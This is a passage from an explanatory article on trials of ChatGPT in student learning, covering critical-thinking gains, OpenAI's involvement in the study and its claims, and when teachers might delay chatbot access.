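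The game, which was unrelated to AI, taught students to explain why an idea should work and when it might fail. Students with neither the game nor ChatGPT scored about 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 points. The game didn't raise scores, but it made the ideas within each recommendation more varied by about half a standard deviation. Students who also used ChatGPT kept this greater variety.

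The trial did not test whether students caught errors, and it did not test them later without ChatGPT to see whether they had learned more. Asirvatham and colleagues write that they "cannot say" whether students acquired and retained knowledge. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) nevertheless says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT" because they had to evaluate its responses. The researchers acknowledge that their design doesn't trace how students thought.

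OpenAI helped run this test of its own product. Two of the study's authors work there, a third contributed while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. In *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda describes the study as a collaboration between the university and the company. However, the researchers registered their plan before collecting data.

After the researchers accounted for other features of the text, recommendations that described when an idea might fail tended to get lower scores. Students marked this way have a reason to leave out their doubts, much as a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" favors models that guess.

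### When students should get access

Li, one of the researchers on the planted-error experiment, advises teachers to build students' basic knowledge before giving them a chatbot. The trial by Fischer, Rau and Rilke seems to conflict with this advice, because students who had to read first gained less on the test than students who could use the chatbot immediately, though the difference was borderline.

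Li wants students to know enough to catch errors, while the other trial measured test scores, not whether students caught them. Ten minutes of reading is also much less preparation than learning the basics of a subject. Both could be right if waiting makes students better at spotting mistakes but deprives them of useful explanations.

The benefit of waiting depends partly on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose two weeks of ordinary lessons raise a student's chance of catching an error from 15% to 40%. In her next 100 chatbot answers, she will catch an average of 0.5 more errors if 2 answers are wrong, and 5 more if 20 are wrong. Waiting therefore makes more sense for a specialised topic on which the chatbot often fails than for textbook biology.

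Teachers may also want to limit access because easy help can make students learn less from practice, even when every answer is right. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study in which learners who could get AI help on demand used it so much that tasks became too easy to learn from. Even highly skilled learners asked for too much help, so waiting until students know the basics may not prevent overuse.
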